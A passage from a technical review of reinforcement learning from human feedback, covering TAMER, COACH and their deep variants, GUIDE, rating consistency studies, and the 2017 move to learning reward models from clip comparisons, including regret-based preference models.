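The extra factor also weakens feedback given later in a live training run. At γ = 0.99 and 33 milliseconds per step, a press ten seconds into a run would have about a twentieth of the effect of one at the start, and a press after a minute would have about a hundred-millionth. The TurtleBot's trainer, who spent up to two minutes on a behaviour, would have had to keep restarting the robot or use a discount factor extremely close to 1.

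### Another COACH

An unrelated method, COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, is also called COACH. It suits actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel, and the person says which way to change the action instead of how good it was. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019) explains that for each part of the action, the person sends +1 for more, −1 for less or nothing. If the car steers at 0.2 and the person signals "more" with a correction size of 0.1, the program adjusts its policy towards 0.3 in that situation. The original method also learns to predict the person's corrections, and the strength of the prediction determines how far each new correction moves the policy.

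A correction gives the agent more information than a plus or minus because it shows where to look for a better action. But the person must know which way is better, while evaluative feedback requires only a judgement of what happened. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues call their neural-network version D-COACH, or Deep COACH, a name that others use for the deep version of MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm.

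## Live scalar feedback with deep networks

TAMER and COACH both relied on people to choose a few numbers that described the agent's situation, such as the 22 features of the first Tetris agents. By 2017, deep neural networks could learn video games from pixels, but they needed tens of millions of frames of practice. A live trainer can send perhaps a thousand signals in 15 minutes, so a deep network trained by a person had to learn much more from each signal.

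### A network that predicts the trainer

Like TAMER, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) predicts the trainer's reward for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It replaces TAMER's weighted sum of features with a neural network that receives the two most recent images of the game screen, 51,200 pixels in all.

The first part of the network compresses these images to 100 numbers. It has about 76,000 parameters, far too many to set from a thousand key presses, so the team trained it beforehand without any human feedback. They collected images from random play and paired this part with a second network trained to rebuild each image from the 100 numbers, an arrangement called an autoencoder. If the rebuilt image resembles the original, the numbers have kept most of what was on the screen. The team then froze the first part and discarded the second network.

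The rest of Deep TAMER's network turns the 100 numbers into one predicted reward for each action. This part has only about 2,000 parameters, and the trainer's feedback changes no others.

When the trainer sends a signal h, the program adjusts the network to reduce this error for each recent step:

w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

As in TAMER, the weight w is the probability that the signal was about that step. Warnell and colleagues treated all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. The agent took about 20 steps per second, so each signal applied to about 76 of them.

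TAMER fitted only the weighted sum of its predictions to the signal. Suppose two steps fall within the window, each with a weight of 0.5, and the trainer sends +1. If TAMER's predictions for the two steps were 2 and 0, it would change nothing, because their weighted sum is already 1. Deep TAMER would move both predictions towards 1. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what trainers mean, but did not test it separately from their other changes.

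TAMER also used each signal once and then discarded it. Deep TAMER stores every signal, together with the steps it may refer to, in a replay buffer. It updates the network whenever a new signal arrives, and every 10 steps using a random sample from the buffer. Trainers sent a signal about once every 25 steps, so roughly five in every seven updates came from stored feedback.

Reusing feedback this way assumes that it stays valid. If a trainer praises a clumsy move early on and later expects better, the praise remains in the buffer and the network keeps learning from it. Knox, Fasel and Stone had instead recommended giving recent signals more weight in TAMER.

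### Fifteen minutes of bowling

Warnell and colleagues tested the method on the Atari game Bowling. The player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball, and can make it swerve once on its way to the pins. A perfect game scores 270. Learning from the score alone is hard because the points arrive dozens of steps after the moves that earned them. Several deep reinforcement learning programs of the time had scored only 35 to 70, even after days of training.

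Nine people each played two games, practised training an agent for 10 minutes, and then trained a new one for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes, and by the end they had passed the score of a professional games tester. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers, and the other three roughly matched them.

Two standard deep reinforcement learning programs, Double DQN and A3C, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. The original TAMER also failed when nine people trained it on the same images, probably because a weighted sum of pixels cannot represent what a trainer likes. Deep TAMER outscored the previous best program for this game, which had learned from human demonstrations.

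Beating trainers who had played only two games is a modest achievement, but the comparison with the professional tester is harder to dismiss. Both results support the old argument for evaluative feedback, that a person can teach a task they cannot perform well. However, the team tested only Bowling, which suits this argument unusually well because anyone can count fallen pins.

The trainers tended to respond only after the pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw or swerve that had decided the result. When eight people used a version with the delay curve that Knox and Stone suggested in 2009, which gives almost no credit to steps more than two seconds old, their agents did worse. So these trainers were often reporting an outcome they had just seen rather than predicting where a move would lead. That works when the outcome arrives within four seconds. If it took a minute, the window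 would have to cover about 1,200 steps, and a single signal would give very little information about any of them.

### Deep COACH in Minecraft

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* extends COACH to deep networks. Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH compresses the image with an autoencoder trained beforehand and then frozen. Feedback then adjusts a small network, with at most 30 units per layer, that sets the probability of each action.

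Deep COACH also has a replay buffer, but it stores short stretches of behaviour instead of single steps. Each stretch contains up to ten steps and ends with the one the trainer responded to, so the program can rebuild COACH's fading trace whenever it reuses a signal. Because the policy has changed since the trainer responded, the program multiplies each action's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time, so an action the agent has almost stopped taking counts for less.

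The other important change makes the agent easier to redirect. The training rule pushes the action probabilities towards being equal, and the agent always takes the most probable action. If three actions have probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, a single minus can make a different action the most probable. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the trainer might have to press minus many times before seeing any effect, and might give up. The theory behind the update requires the agent to choose actions at random according to their probabilities, but the researchers dropped this requirement because a trainer can't easily judge an agent that keeps switching between actions.

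The researchers tested Deep COACH in a square room in the video game Minecraft, with a gold block in the middle. The agent could go forward, turn left or turn right, and saw only a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. They slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give trainers time to react. Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals.

| Task | Deep COACH | Deep TAMER | Original COACH |
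|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the gold block (five trials) | Reached it consistently after a few attempts | Reached it consistently after a few attempts | Sometimes failed to reach it at all |
| Keep walking clockwise round the edge of the room (three trials) | Circled the room, with brief lapses | Circled with frequent stops, and in some trials forgot the behaviour for good | Moved with little regularity |

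The original COACH, which used a linear policy on the same compressed images, sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback could change the policy. Deep TAMER's credit windows overlapped, so feedback on a left turn also affected the right turn just before it, and the agent could end up turning back and forth.

Poole and Lee describe Deep COACH as better than both rivals at every behaviour, but the Minecraft results are less one-sided. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably, though it needed many more signals before its behaviour began to change. The difference is clearer in the patrol task, which rests on three trials for each algorithm.

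The only trainers were two of the paper's authors. At first they gave mostly negative feedback, unlike the untrained people who taught Sophie, and they gave less of it as the agent improved. The paper presents this decline as evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy. But both trainers knew the theory, and the same decline occurred with Deep TAMER. The experiment shows that fewer than 100 signals can be enough to train a network from pixels, at least for people who know how it learns.

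### Rating at every moment

Deep TAMER and Deep COACH learn only from the trainer's feedback, even when the task has its own score. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) combined the trainer's feedback with the task's score and tested the method with 50 adults who had no training in the tasks or the algorithms.

A GUIDE trainer rates the agent's behavior on a continuous scale from −1 to 1 by moving the mouse over a window, rather than by pressing keys. The program reads a rating at every step. It matches ratings to steps by assuming a fixed delay, two seconds in one game and one second in the other two, so it needs no probabilities. It also does not have to interpret a lack of feedback, although a mouse left in one place would presumably keep sending the same rating.

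The program adds each rating to the game's own reward, and a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, DDPG, maximises the total with a discount factor of 0.99. Knox and Stone had found that maximising human reward this way can trap an agent in a loop when the task ends at the goal. GUIDE's two maze games are partly protected against this because each step subtracts 1 point and a rating adds at most 1, so no loop can earn a positive total, while reaching the goal earns 10 points.

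Rating every step also requires a person to watch every step, so GUIDE trains another neural network to take over. While the person rates, the network learns to predict the ratings from the agent's observations and actions. To keep the network from just memorising the ratings, GUIDE holds back one run in five to check its predictions. After ten minutes the person leaves, and the predicted ratings replace the real ones for another ten.

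A short-sighted TAMER agent would gain little from practising alone with a model of its trainer. GUIDE's agent looks further ahead, so even if the predicted ratings never change, it can keep practising to learn which moves lead to well-rated situations later.

The agent had to find a treasure in one maze game and catch a moving opponent in the other. It saw only the parts of the maze it had explored, and each attempt lasted at most 15 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report that GUIDE's success rates were up to 30% higher than those of DDPG without a trainer. GUIDE reached the same level as ordinary reinforcement learning in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it beat a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous movement by up to 40 percentage points.

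The first comparison is good evidence that ordinary people's ratings can speed up learning from images. The second doesn't show why GUIDE did better than Deep TAMER, because GUIDE also used the game's reward, planned further ahead and received finer ratings. Deep TAMER does badly at some other tasks with continuous movement. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports average final scores for agents that learned from scalar feedback in three simulated tasks. Deep TAMER scored 33 with a walker, 31 with a running cheetah and 74 with a four-legged robot. R-PEBBLE, which fits a reward model to the feedback and then maximises long-term reward, scored 363, 522 and 544.

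GUIDE's third game was a version of Bowling, in which all the methods performed about equally well. The agent chose the ball's starting position and swerve in one decision, then received the number of pins as its reward. Without the Atari version's delay of dozens of steps between a move and its result, ordinary reinforcement learning needed little help. Deep TAMER's large lead in the Atari version may therefore have come mostly from trainers giving feedback during that delay.

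Before training, each person took six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes. People who scored higher trained better agents (p = 0.001), and the 15 best came close to the results of a detailed reward function that experts wrote by hand. The paper prints the correlation as 7.522, which must be a mistake because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The tests may have picked out people who were more attentive or more used to computer games, so they do not show which ability matters.

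The evidence for the learned replacement is weaker. Zhang and colleagues show examples of sensible predictions on new runs, but they do not compare the second ten minutes with and without the predicted ratings. Ji and Chen found that similar clips in these data often received very different scores, and they argue that a network fitted directly to such scores may learn an unreliable reward. Their method first converts ratings given within a few seconds of each other into comparisons.

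### Ten points or two

A fine scale can carry more information than a plus or minus, but only if people use it consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this with 90 online workers. They watched three-second clips, each showing one movement of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. After 100 clips, the same clips played again in the same order, without warning.

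| Two answers to the same clip count as agreeing if | Average agreement | Agreement expected if every answer were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Both are "good" or both are "bad" | 76.3% | 50% |
| The scores are identical | 25.2% | 9% |
| The scores differ by at most 1 | 58.2% | 26% |
| The scores differ by at most 2 | 77.7% | 40% |

People repeated their earlier score exactly only a quarter of the time. Yu and colleagues found that scores were about as consistent as "good" and "bad" once they counted scores within two points of each other as agreeing. This allowance is probably not too generous, because someone answering at random would agree with their earlier answers less often under it than with two buttons (last column). The column is only a rough guide, since real people favour some answers over others, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

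Both groups also changed their standards. Between the two viewings, the average rating moved by more than about a tenth of the average or the scale's midpoint for 74 of the 90 workers, and 48 of them became more generous. The robot did exactly the same things both times, so ratings can drift even when the agent does not improve. This doesn't fit the idea that trainers simply raise their standards over time, though people might have behaved differently if the robot had visibly learned.

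Yu and colleagues compared scores and two-button feedback with the quantities that TAMER, policy shaping and COACH are each designed to learn. They found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of feedback tracked the quality of the robot's actions, but their study of 90 people could have missed one.

Individual workers used the scale in very different ways. On average, a worker's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the others, compared with 58% for "good" and "bad". A 6 may be a complaint from someone who usually gives 8 or 9, and praise from someone who usually gives 3. Yu and colleagues therefore designed a correction called STEADY, which learns each person's use of the scale as the scores arrive:

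1. It sorts the first 20 scores into a positive group, above the person's average, and a negative group, at or below it.
2. It adds each later score to whichever group leaves the two groups further apart.
3. If the groups overlap too much, it swaps the lowest positive score and the highest negative one between them.
4. It turns each score into a plus or minus with a weight. A score far from the opposite group gets more weight, and one close to it gets less.

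For the person who usually gives 8 or 9, a 6 therefore becomes a minus, although it lies above the middle of the scale.

To see whether this helped, the team trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. On a scale from −50 to 14, agents trained on scores corrected by STEADY averaged 4.22 points more than those trained on "good" and "bad" labels and 5.12 points more than those trained on raw scores, so raw scores did no better than the two labels. Simpler corrections, such as counting every score above 5 as positive, also did worse than STEADY, by about 5 or 6 points.

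A ten-point scale can beat thumbs up or down, but in this experiment it did so only after a correction for each person's rating habits. The task was easy, and the web page waited for an answer after each clip, so the workers faced none of the time pressure of live training.

Designers can also help people score consistently. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the screen showed each new example next to four that the person had already scored, and the person could revise the earlier scores. In a very small test on another button-pressing task, about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy.

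### Faces and brain signals

Another way to reduce the trainer's work is to read reactions that people give anyway. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) used videos of 498 museum visitors training the Super Mario agent, after excluding unusable sessions. They trained a neural network to tell from two seconds of video whether a visitor had just pressed the key for reward or punishment, and tested it on visitors left out of the training data.

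The network was right 66% of the time for visitors with the ordinary display, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 78% for visitors who could see their rivals' scores and had been told that the agent would learn from their faces. These visitors moved their faces more, so part of the gain came from deliberate acting.

Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded sessions to new agents, replacing each key press with the network's guess. For the group of visitors with the most readable faces, the agents scored about 10, compared with about 20 when they received the correct signs. For the other three groups, the guesses worked only slightly better than random feedback.

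Even that result came from an easier problem than live use would pose, because the program looked at faces only around the moments when people pressed a key. A live program would also have to work out whether a smile was a reaction to the agent. One researcher who tried to train agents from such reactions alone told Robohub that it "was just so hard", and now combines the reactions with a button for good and bad.

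Brain signals have produced a more encouraging result in simulation. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a program decoded people's neural responses and used them as frequent rewards for a robot arm that had to move an object around an obstacle. The arm learned much better than with a reward only for success, and about as well as with a detailed, hand-designed reward function. Like GUIDE, this method gives the agent feedback between successes, but the trainer doesn't have to press or move anything.

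## The 2017 switch to comparisons of short clips

A live trainer can teach an agent only while watching it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed that limit in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked people to choose between short recorded clips of an agent's behaviour, fitted a reward model to the choices, and used the model's rewards to train the agent while nobody was watching. OpenAI later used the same approach of learning from comparisons to train ChatGPT.

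The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to teach tasks in which a person can recognise good behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it, which is the old argument for evaluative feedback. They also wanted the method to work on large problems with little human time, so they moved away from live training.

### Clips, choices and a reward model

Three processes run side by side, and none waits for the others:

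1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that they can't tell.
3. The program adjusts the reward model, a neural network that predicts a reward for each step, to fit the person's choices.

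The third process needs a rule that links rewards to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. The Elo system in chess similarly converts the gap between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other. Here, equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

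The program's error on each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the clip the person chose. If it gave one clip a probability of 0.73, the error is 0.31 when the person chose that clip and 1.31 when they chose the other. Changing the network to reduce the average error raises the predicted reward of steps that tend to appear in the clips people choose. A tie counts half for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the person couldn't judge. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make slips even when the better clip is obvious.

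The program trained several reward models on different samples of the choices and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This was a rough method, and in some tasks it worked less well than picking pairs at random.

Continuing to ask for comparisons throughout training mattered more. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent in the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The early clips showed only a beginner's play, so the reward model had little information about anything better. In the Atari games, the program also kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would have enough influence. Deep TAMER, by contrast, kept learning from everything in its buffer.

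### The case against a live trainer

Contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical question. Each experiment with human feedback needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience.

In the Atari experiments, a run with human feedback used 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, so people saw at most 275,000 steps. The agent practised for 50 million steps, which puts the share people saw at about 0.55% at most. (In the abstract for the conference proceedings, Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1%.) At 15 steps per second, 50 million steps is about 926 hours of play, which would take a live trainer almost four months to watch at eight hours a day.

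Christiano and colleagues objected that MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH and Pilarski and colleagues' prosthetic arm learn only during episodes in which a trainer is giving feedback, which seemed infeasible for games that take thousands of hours to master. They treated TAMER differently because it also learns a model of reward. They objected that its designers had tested it only in much simpler settings, where an agent can learn the desired policy fairly quickly.

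The arithmetic is hard to dispute for an agent that needs 50 million steps, but that number depends on the learning algorithm as well as the game. Deep TAMER learned Bowling with only 15 minutes of live training. Bowling was not among the seven games that Christiano and colleagues used, so the two results don't show which method would do better on the same task.

In 2017, the five hours of labelling for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and computing power cost about $25. Reducing the number of questions further would therefore have saved little.

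### Robots

The first tests used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward or a two-legged one walk. Each task had a programmed reward, which the team hid from the agent and used to score it. They compared human answers with synthetic ones from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher programmed reward.

With 700 synthetic or human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they slightly outperformed it. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. But in the Ant task, with a four-legged robot, human answers did better than synthetic ones. The team had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

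These are strong results for so little feedback, but they provide weaker evidence about people than about the algorithm. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the results with synthetic feedback average five. One of the researchers gave the feedback in two of the eight tasks. In the others, contractors followed written rules about what counted as good, so they were applying someone else's stated goal.

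### Atari games

The Atari games were harder. With synthetic answers, the agents matched ordinary reinforcement learning or came close to its performance in BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 comparisons. They reached a similar level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved substantially but never matched it.

Contractors gave 5,500 answers per game. In most games, their answers worked about as well as the same number of synthetic answers, or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. The contractors sometimes made mistakes or disagreed, and they worked at uneven rates, so their answers could cluster around a few kinds of situation. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

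But in Enduro, a racing game, the agent the contractors trained did better than the one trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets little reward to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which is the kind of foresight TAMER requires of its trainers.

Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours that had no programmed reward. The hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* says that the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during that time. DeepMind (2017) presented the backflip as an example of what about half an hour of feedback from a non-expert could achieve. In their paper, however, Christiano and colleagues say that they gave the feedback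 for all the new behaviours themselves.

### Comparisons or scores

The team chose comparisons over numerical scores because it found comparisons "easier for humans to provide in some domains, while being equally useful" for learning what people prefer. The evidence that comparisons are easier differs from the evidence that they are equally useful.

The researchers say people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the robots. They report no measurements of this, so the claim is based on their experience while developing the method. Other researchers later tested ratings and comparisons against each other.

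They did test usefulness experimentally. They replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip and trained the reward model to minimise the squared difference between predicted and true totals. Everything else in the method stayed the same. For the robots, comparisons worked much better. For Atari, the two kinds of feedback gave clearly different results in individual games, but neither was consistently better.

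"Equally useful" is therefore a fair summary of the Atari results, but it understates how well comparisons did on the robots. The scores in this experiment were exact reward totals, not human ratings, so human inconsistency doesn't explain why they did worse. Christiano and colleagues attribute the difference to the widely varying size of the robots' rewards, which makes totals difficult to predict. With comparisons, the model only has to get the order and rough gap right. In Atari, the program had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, which removed most of that difficulty. A rating scale with fixed ends would also limit the size of the numbers, so the robot result is weak evidence of how well people's ratings would have worked.

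The experiment also shows that scores can use the rest of the method. Many of its advantages over live training come from the recording and the reward model, not from asking people to compare:

| Advantage over live scalar feedback | Could scores have it too? |
|---|---|
| People need not agree on what a number means | Only with a correction for each person's habits |
| The judgement is easier to make consistently | No, if the claim is right |
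| Nobody has to react in time | Yes, by scoring recorded clips |
| The agent can practise while nobody watches | Yes, with a reward model fitted to scores |
| The program can choose which behaviour to ask about | Yes |
| The agent can plan far ahead | Yes, with the same risk of loops |

Zhang and colleagues give another reason for the change: people find it hard to judge a single movement of an unfamiliar body, but can see how a stretch of movement turns out. This is also a reason to show clips, though people can score a clip instead of comparing it with another. GUIDE and R-PEBBLE later combined scalar feedback with a learned reward and far-sighted learning.

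### A bonus that cancels

Comparisons do have one advantage that follows from the mathematics. Suppose a trainer thinks each step to the right in the corridor deserves +1 and each step to the left deserves −1. One clip shows the robot going right twice, for a total of 2. Another shows it going left and then right, for a total of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that the trainer prefers the first clip is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88.

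Suppose a generous trainer adds 2 to every step. The totals become 6 and 4, but the gap is still 2, so the probability is still 0.88. In general, a bonus of c on each of k steps multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by e^(kc), which cancels.

If this trainer gave scores instead, the program would learn that a step left is worth +1 and a step right +3. The robot could then earn reward forever by pacing back and forth, the kind of positive circuit that trapped Knox and Stone's frogs. The comparisons do not reflect the bonus, and a person choosing between two clips cannot give more praise than punishment overall.

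A bonus cancels only if it is the same on every step and the clips are equally long. With a bonus of 2 per step, a three-step clip would gain 2 more than a two-step clip. The formula also doesn't remove a bias towards particular behaviour. A person who is too fond of one clumsy movement will keep choosing the clips that contain it.

### The constant that comparisons leave out

Because the same bonus on every step cancels out when two clips are compared, no number of choices can show how large the bonus is, or whether an ordinary step is worth more or less than zero.

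Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches the dock and the run ends, so the best policy is to go straight there. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot two steps from the dock would then earn 1.99 by docking and 100 by staying in the corridor forever. The two reward functions favour opposite behaviour, but they give identical predictions about which of two clips a person will prefer if the clips are equally long and taken before the run ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use the same change from −1 to +1 to show that comparisons based on total reward cannot always reveal the goal.

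The missing constant does no harm if all runs have the same length or never end, as in Knox and Stone's continuing tasks. Christiano and colleagues set up their tasks this way, but did so because an ending can reveal what the task is about. A robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on, and the Atari program hid the ends of lives and games from the agent, which made each game one continuous task. They also shifted the predicted rewards to average zero, though any other average would work as well when nothing ends.

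Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers often fix the length of runs partly because this method does so badly otherwise. In their own grid worlds, where runs could end early, it failed badly with both human and synthetic comparisons until they let clips continue past the end of a run, as if the robot were sitting in the dock, and fixed the reward for sitting at zero. A choice between walking and sitting then gives evidence of whether walking is worth more than nothing. In 2023, Knox and colleagues found in 30 small grid worlds that such clips moved the learned values closer to the right level but not all the way to it.

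### Judging the decisions

The Bradley–Terry formula in the 2017 method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose a robot is in a long corridor where each step gives a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the dock, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both totals are −2, so the formula predicts an even split, but nearly everyone would choose the first clip.

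Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead. The regret of a step is

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

where the stars mean that the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards. It measures how much the step costs compared with the best one available, and a clip's regret is the sum over its steps. The clip that goes towards the dock has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them. Putting minus the regret into the formula in place of the total reward gives the first clip a probability of 0.98.

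Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed. Unlike the advantage in COACH, it compares an action with the best possible behaviour, so it stays the same as the agent improves. A trainer's rising standards might matter less in a comparison anyway, because if they lowered the trainer's opinion of both clips equally, the preference between the clips wouldn't change.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and paid a dollar or two for each move. Coins earned it a little and roadblocks lost it a little. The workers drove the van themselves and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

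| How the prediction was made | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.69 |
| Total reward in each clip | 0.62 |
| Regret of each clip | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the choices better than total reward did, but neither predicted them well. A program would get regret's error of 0.57 by giving the chosen clip a probability of about 57% each time. The equivalent probability for total reward is 54%. Ties account for part of the error, since even a perfect prediction of a tie has an error of 0.69. The result comes from one game in which people knew exactly what everything was worth.

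More direct evidence comes from pairs of clips with the same difference in reward. People still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to its start, so they were not just adding up the reward in each clip.

The method based on regret succeeded more often when trained on between 18 and 90 preferences, but with about 180 or more, both methods learned to drive the van almost perfectly. Knox and colleagues had collected an extra batch of comparisons to help the method based on total reward, which did worse than random driving without them.

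### Asking a different question

People may judge by regret only because nobody tells them not to. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games they added that it didn't matter if one agent had more lives or had reached a higher level. Contractors who followed these instructions would ignore both the future and the starting position, and judge only the reward in the clip. The Enduro contractors' preference for near-overtaking suggests that they did not always comply, or that they counted progress as one of the events they saw.

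In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how far such guidance can change people's choices. Using the delivery game, they tried to move one group towards judging by total reward and another towards judging by regret, with a third group as a control.

| Method | People per group | Moved towards total reward? | Moved towards regret? |
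|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure for each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

In the last row's experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups chose the path that had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". Only the wording about immediate outcomes made a significant difference (p < 0.05), and the difference was small.

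The groups were small, so the failures to find an effect are weak evidence. But in the third experiment, the regret account fitted the control group, whom nobody had tried to influence, better than the total-reward account fitted the people taught to use total reward. It seems easier to let people keep judging decisions than to train them to judge total reward instead.

Training people to fit the formula also doesn't guarantee a better agent. In the first game, the workers who had learned to add up rewards gave answers that matched the usual method's assumption, yet the method learned comparatively poorly from those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this is because even accurate totals leave too much about the reward undetermined.

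### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by total reward, it learns estimates of the optimal advantage instead of rewards. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. Knox and colleagues worked out what happens when an agent treats these estimates as rewards.

Perfect estimates cause no problems, because the most an agent can earn is 0, and only by taking the best action every time. Any loop that includes a mistake has a negative total. The scores also make learning faster, because each one already accounts for the future. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, an agent learned in fewer steps from estimated advantages than from the true reward. This may explain why the 2017 method works so well even though its assumption about people seems wrong.

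Estimated scores contain errors, and because choices between clips don't determine the constant added to every score, the scores can all be slightly too high or too low. Even a small shift can trap a planning agent in a loop or make it rush to the wrong exit. Taking the highest-scoring action at each step, as TAMER does, avoids the problem and requires no planning.

### Means treated as ends

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a related account that leaves out the correction for where a clip started. In this account, people add the reward in a clip to the value they expect to follow from its last state. A chess player asked to compare two stretches of play would similarly look at the final positions.

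*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this can mislead an agent whose reward model scores states. Suppose an agent waits in a lobby and has a 1% chance per step of reaching a doorway. Each step in the doorway gives a reward of −1, but the next step can take the agent to a prize that gives 100, after which it returns to the lobby. Going for the prize every time gives an average reward of about 0.97 per step. Now suppose people like clips that end in the doorway, and the model learns to give the doorway a reward of 5. Under the learned rewards, the agent gets 5 per step by standing in the doorway and only about 1.03 by going for the prize. So it stays in the doorway, where its true reward is −1 per step.

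The optimal advantage would not have this effect, because it is negative for standing still in the doorway. The harm arises when the model rewards the agent for being in a promising place, whether or not the agent makes progress.

Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment that combined comparisons with demonstrations. An agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. This looks like the doorway problem, but people's comparisons may not be the cause. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the experiment's method assumed that a human demonstration was always better than the agent's own behaviour, and anyone demonstrating the game would have used the ladder.

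Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 results as evidence that people's choices reflect reward they expect later, but this support is also weaker than it may appear. Christiano and colleagues suggested that their reward model gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward, but they were explaining the success of 1,400 synthetic comparisons. Those comparisons depended only on the reward within each clip, so the credit for behaviour that leads to later reward must have come from fitting the model. The Enduro result is better evidence about people because it used human answers.

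Marklund and Van Roy also object that explaining preferences by regret requires people to understand the task. Someone might wrongly believe that a robot leaving the left edge of a map will reappear on the right, next to a treasure, and so prefer clips in which it goes left. A program that has the correct map, and is built on the assumption that the person knows it too, will infer that something on the left is valuable. They propose learning the person's rewards and expectations separately, and support this with a theorem and simulations.

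These problems matter less when nothing follows the behaviour that people judge. In the language-model training that Knox and colleagues examined in 2023, including ChatGPT's, people compared single answers, and the model learned to give the highest-scoring answer without counting later turns in the conversation. This is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0, as TAMER does. Knox and colleagues found this hard to justify if the scores are rewards, since a conversation has many turns, but natural if they are advantages, which already account for the later effects of a choice.

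## Scores and comparisons tested against each other

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used only scores that a program had calculated exactly, so they could not tell whether people judge better by scoring or by comparing. Other researchers have asked people for both kinds of judgement, first in online estimation tasks and later with simulated robots and language models.

Their results conflict, partly because a program can turn people's scores into comparisons. The question people answer and the data the program learns from are therefore separate choices, and many experiments vary only one of them.

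### More information and more noise

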